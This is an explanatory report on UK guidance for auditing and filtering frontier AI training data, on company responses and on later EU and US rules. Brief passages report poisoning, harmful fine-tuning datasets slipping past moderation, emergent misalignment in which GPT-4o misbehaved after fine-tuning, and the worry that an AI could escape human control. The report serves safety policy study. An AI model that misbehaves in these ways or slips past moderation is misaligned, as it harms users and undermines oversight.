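The data chapter describes four practices. The first is that, before collecting any data, a company should consider which laws apply, such as those on privacy and copyright, and whether it could use less data. The government reasons that harmful content is less likely to get into a smaller collection, and recommends exploring data pruning, which can improve a model while reducing the amount of text it needs. But pruning for quality could make hazardous science a larger share of the data, because common quality classifiers favour academic writing.

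Next, the company should audit the data before training on it. The audit should cover the data for fine-tuning and for tools such as classifiers, as well as the pretraining data. The government suggests using software to scan large datasets and people to check the results. It lists five kinds of content to look for:

- information that could make a model more dangerous, such as how to manufacture weapons
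- private or sensitive information, including addresses and security vulnerabilities
- biases, such as too little data about some groups of people
- harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material and hate speech
- misinformation

The government suggests consulting biosecurity experts because non-experts may not recognise text that would help someone make a biological weapon. O'Brien and colleagues later used a language model to choose the terms for their biology blocklist. This saves experts a lot of time, but someone still has to judge whether the filter catches the facts that matter most.

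The government doesn't say how much of each kind of content is acceptable, and the aims can conflict. C4's blocklist was meant to remove obscenity, but it also removed a lot of harmless text by and about minorities. A company that acted on the fourth item in the list could make the third worse. The government suggests adding data where something is missing, but the chapter doesn't recommend checking what a filter has removed.

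The stated concern about misinformation is that a model will give inaccurate answers. Later experiments on emergent misalignment gave a stronger reason for concern, at least in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on subtly wrong advice about health or car maintenance made it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

The government also wants companies to audit the datasets that customers upload for fine-tuning, while protecting the customers' privacy. It argues that knowing their own models helps companies spot problems early. Egler and colleagues found that content moderation missed harmful datasets in which every example looked harmless, so an audit has to look at the dataset as a whole.

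The third practice is to act on the results. A data audit is particularly useful before development starts, when there is no model to test. The company should remove harmful data "where appropriate", but it could also keep some for safety training, for example by fine-tuning a model on labelled harmful text to refuse related requests. Later work supports keeping some toxic text, since models trained only on the cleanest data were slightly easier to misuse. Keeping technical knowledge may be less necessary, because removing medical words made Rathi and Radford's model better at learning to refuse health questions.

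Finally, the government suggests that companies let outsiders audit the data. Because training data is commercially valuable, companies could give auditors controlled access or a synthetic dataset without the sensitive information. The synthetic version would be of little use for checking a hazard filter, because the auditor needs to know what the filter missed in the real data. The government also suggests that companies publish general information about their sources and audits, and give more sensitive details directly to regulators and auditors.

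### The government's caveats and the later experiments

The government wrote that data curation could add a layer of defence but "may prove insufficient" to prevent dangerous behaviour, because AI systems were becoming better at generalising. It also warned that a model can sometimes reason about or discover information that its developer left out of the training data.

The experiments support the chapter's conclusion better than its reasoning. In the biology experiments, filtering was least effective when researchers supplied the missing information, either in the prompt or through further training, so the model did not have to work out the answer from harmless text. The warning about "discovering" information might cover a document in the prompt, but the chapter does not mention further training, which is the main threat to an open-weight model.

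Models can also fill some gaps by generalising, as Marosi and Antal's chess models did. Today's frontier models reason far better than any model in the filtering experiments, so the government's warning has probably become more important since 2023.

The experiments on poisoning and emergent misalignment showed that a small number of bad examples can matter more than the size of the dataset. The chapter's description of the amount and variety of training data as "simple, reliable predictors of risk" therefore also looks too simple now, although the government does acknowledge that small fine-tuning datasets have a disproportionately large influence.

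Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, reviewed the government's list in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He called the data proposals "fine, though pretty minor" and doubted they would be important for long. This view makes sense if the main danger is an AI system that escapes human control, since removing virology papers would do little to prevent that. He also thought independent risk assessments were a glaring omission from the government's requests.

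### What the companies told the government

The government's request seems to have included little about dangerous knowledge. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) appears to reproduce the questions. The one on data mentions "privacy, copyright, and bias, among others" and covers how the company collects, curates and controls access to data. A company could answer it fully without discussing weapons, so the companies' silence about weapons is weak evidence that they didn't filter text about them.

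OpenAI (2023) gave the clearest list of what it removed: hate speech, adult content, spam, and websites that mainly collect personal data. In the same document, it described tests in which GPT-4 shortened the time needed for research on CBRN weapons, sometimes by several hours. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information. Most of the model's training data came from the public web, so a CBRN filter might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI did not mention one in its answer on data. It had CBRN filters by the following year, when it released GPT-4o.

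Google DeepMind (2023) said that researchers who wanted to use a dataset had to apply to a dedicated data team. The application started a review of the data's origin, content and licence, with advice from ethics, security and legal staff. The company might then alter the data, for example by filtering it to comply with the law. Such a review could catch hazardous material, but the company did not say in its answer whether reviewers looked for it.

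Amazon reviewed datasets for bias, toxicity, and legal and quality problems before training its Titan models. It also said that it screened out data that could make its models less safe or reliable. It treated its own training data as confidential and emphasised that customers could fine-tune models privately. Confidential training data and private fine-tuning both make an audit harder, though they don't rule one out.

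Microsoft wrote that its product teams might have to assess whether a dataset was large, suitable and inclusive enough. It also discussed copyright at length and promised that each customer alone could use its fine-tuning data. In its own copy of the response, Microsoft asked the government to read its answers alongside OpenAI's, because it offered OpenAI's models in its products.

Shortly after the government published its guidance, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with it. They found that Anthropic had written only about users' data and had not explained how it collected, audited or cleaned its training datasets, and they thought it seemed to have misunderstood the question. The timing may have contributed. The government showed companies the guidance before publishing it, but Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy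 enquiries* reproduces answers from a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before publication.

The 15 reviewers gave each company up to two points for each of 42 practices. Anthropic still had the highest total, at 82%, and lost points mainly on data. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Meta lost most of its points on protecting model weights and preventing misuse, and the reviewers did not single out its data controls. Meta later said it had excluded sources with a lot of personal information from the training data for its Llama 3 models. Inflection was a late addition to the list, and neither this review nor MIRI's assessed it.

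No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data. The scores are based on what the companies wrote, so a company may have done more or less than it described.

### What has followed in Britain

The summit led to an agreement on testing models rather than data. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, governments would test the next generation of models before and after release. The UK created the AI Safety Institute for this kind of work. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on national security. Meyer (2025) called this change significant in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

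The institute has contributed more to the evidence on filtering than to any rules about it. Its researchers helped run the experiments on hazardous biology text and on protein models. It also works with companies on research. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would share access to its models, data and ideas with the institute, though this may or may not include training data.

This access depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A company that can withhold a finished model can also withhold its training data, which is more commercially sensitive and much harder to inspect.

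Later British guidance on training data has been mainly about security. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. It asks developers to record where they obtained public training data, because they may discover only after training that someone poisoned it. These records would also help developers trace hazardous text to its source, but the code does not ask them to filter out weapons knowledge.

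Britain still has no general law on frontier AI. *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand* (Coulter, 2025) reported that the Labour government elected in 2024 had moved away from calls to regulate the technology.

### Company frameworks and the industry's view

At the next international summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a broader set of voluntary commitments. Sixteen agreed to publish policies explaining how they would test for severe risks and reduce them, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation organisation METR. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that the number more than doubled that year.

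A company can sign these commitments without filtering its data, because it chooses its own safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists data filtering as a common way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. This suggests leading companies consider it legitimate, but doesn't show which of them use it or how well.

### The EU's disclosure duties

The EU's AI Act goes further, mostly by requiring disclosure. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to publish a summary of the models' training content. This requirement led to the summaries for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

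Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers where the data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, but the public does not see it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", although filtering is most useful for models that anyone can download.

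The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, and they can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, training a model to refuse requests, and screening its inputs and outputs. Because these are only examples, a company that follows the code can choose other measures if they reduce the risk enough.

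OpenAI signed the code in 2025, according to CIO Dive. It has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for specific regulatory obligations. Its contents page has sections on safety mitigations and CBRN risks but no separate one on training data.

The AI Office is better placed than the public to find out whether a filter works, because it can demand information, evaluate models itself and fine companies that don't comply. It could, for example, ask how much text a hazard filter removed, though the law does not guarantee that the public would learn the answer.

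### US rules and international advice

California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. AB 2013, which is more directly about data, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. Outsiders would learn very little from a vague answer such as "to improve quality and safety".

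In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a bill that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

US federal guidance is voluntary. In 2024, the standards agency NIST published a risk-management profile for generative AI, whose suggestions include assessing training data for CBRN information. The profile resembles the British advice, which is also voluntary. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues reviews the evidence for governments without recommending particular policies, so it places no duty on developers.

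| Rule or guidance | Position on filtering | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| UK guidance (2023) | Suggested | Outsiders invited by the company |
| EU public summary | Disclosure, mainly about illegal content | The public can read it; the AI Office can enforce it |
| EU technical documentation | Disclosure of filtering methods | The AI Office, on request |
| EU Code of Practice | Suggested as one of several measures | The AI Office |
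| California's SB 53 | Disclosure only if the company includes filtering in its framework | The public can read it; the state attorney general can enforce it |
| California's AB 2013 | Disclosure of any cleaning and its purpose | The public can read it |
| Illinois law | No specific duty to filter | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| NIST profile (2024) | Suggests assessing data for CBRN information | Nobody |
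| *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | No duty | Nobody |

### What an auditor would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies make too little use of non-public information, which auditors in more established industries rely on heavily. It proposes standard "assurance levels" so that readers can tell what a particular audit can conclude. An auditor who sees only a company's description of its filter can't measure the filter's recall.

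Even an auditor with access to the data would struggle to rule out hazardous text by sampling, because such text is so rare. Suppose an auditor draws 30,000 documents at random from a filtered dataset, and experts read them all and find nothing hazardous. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of hazardous documents in the dataset is below about 3/30,000, or 0.01%. In a dataset of 1 billion documents, that still allows for almost 100,000 hazardous ones.

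The auditor would learn more by concentrating on documents that contain terms from a blocklist, or by adding known hazardous documents to a copy of the data and counting how many the filter catches. The first method requires access to the data, and the second requires access to the filter. A company could provide access to both on its own computers without handing over copies.
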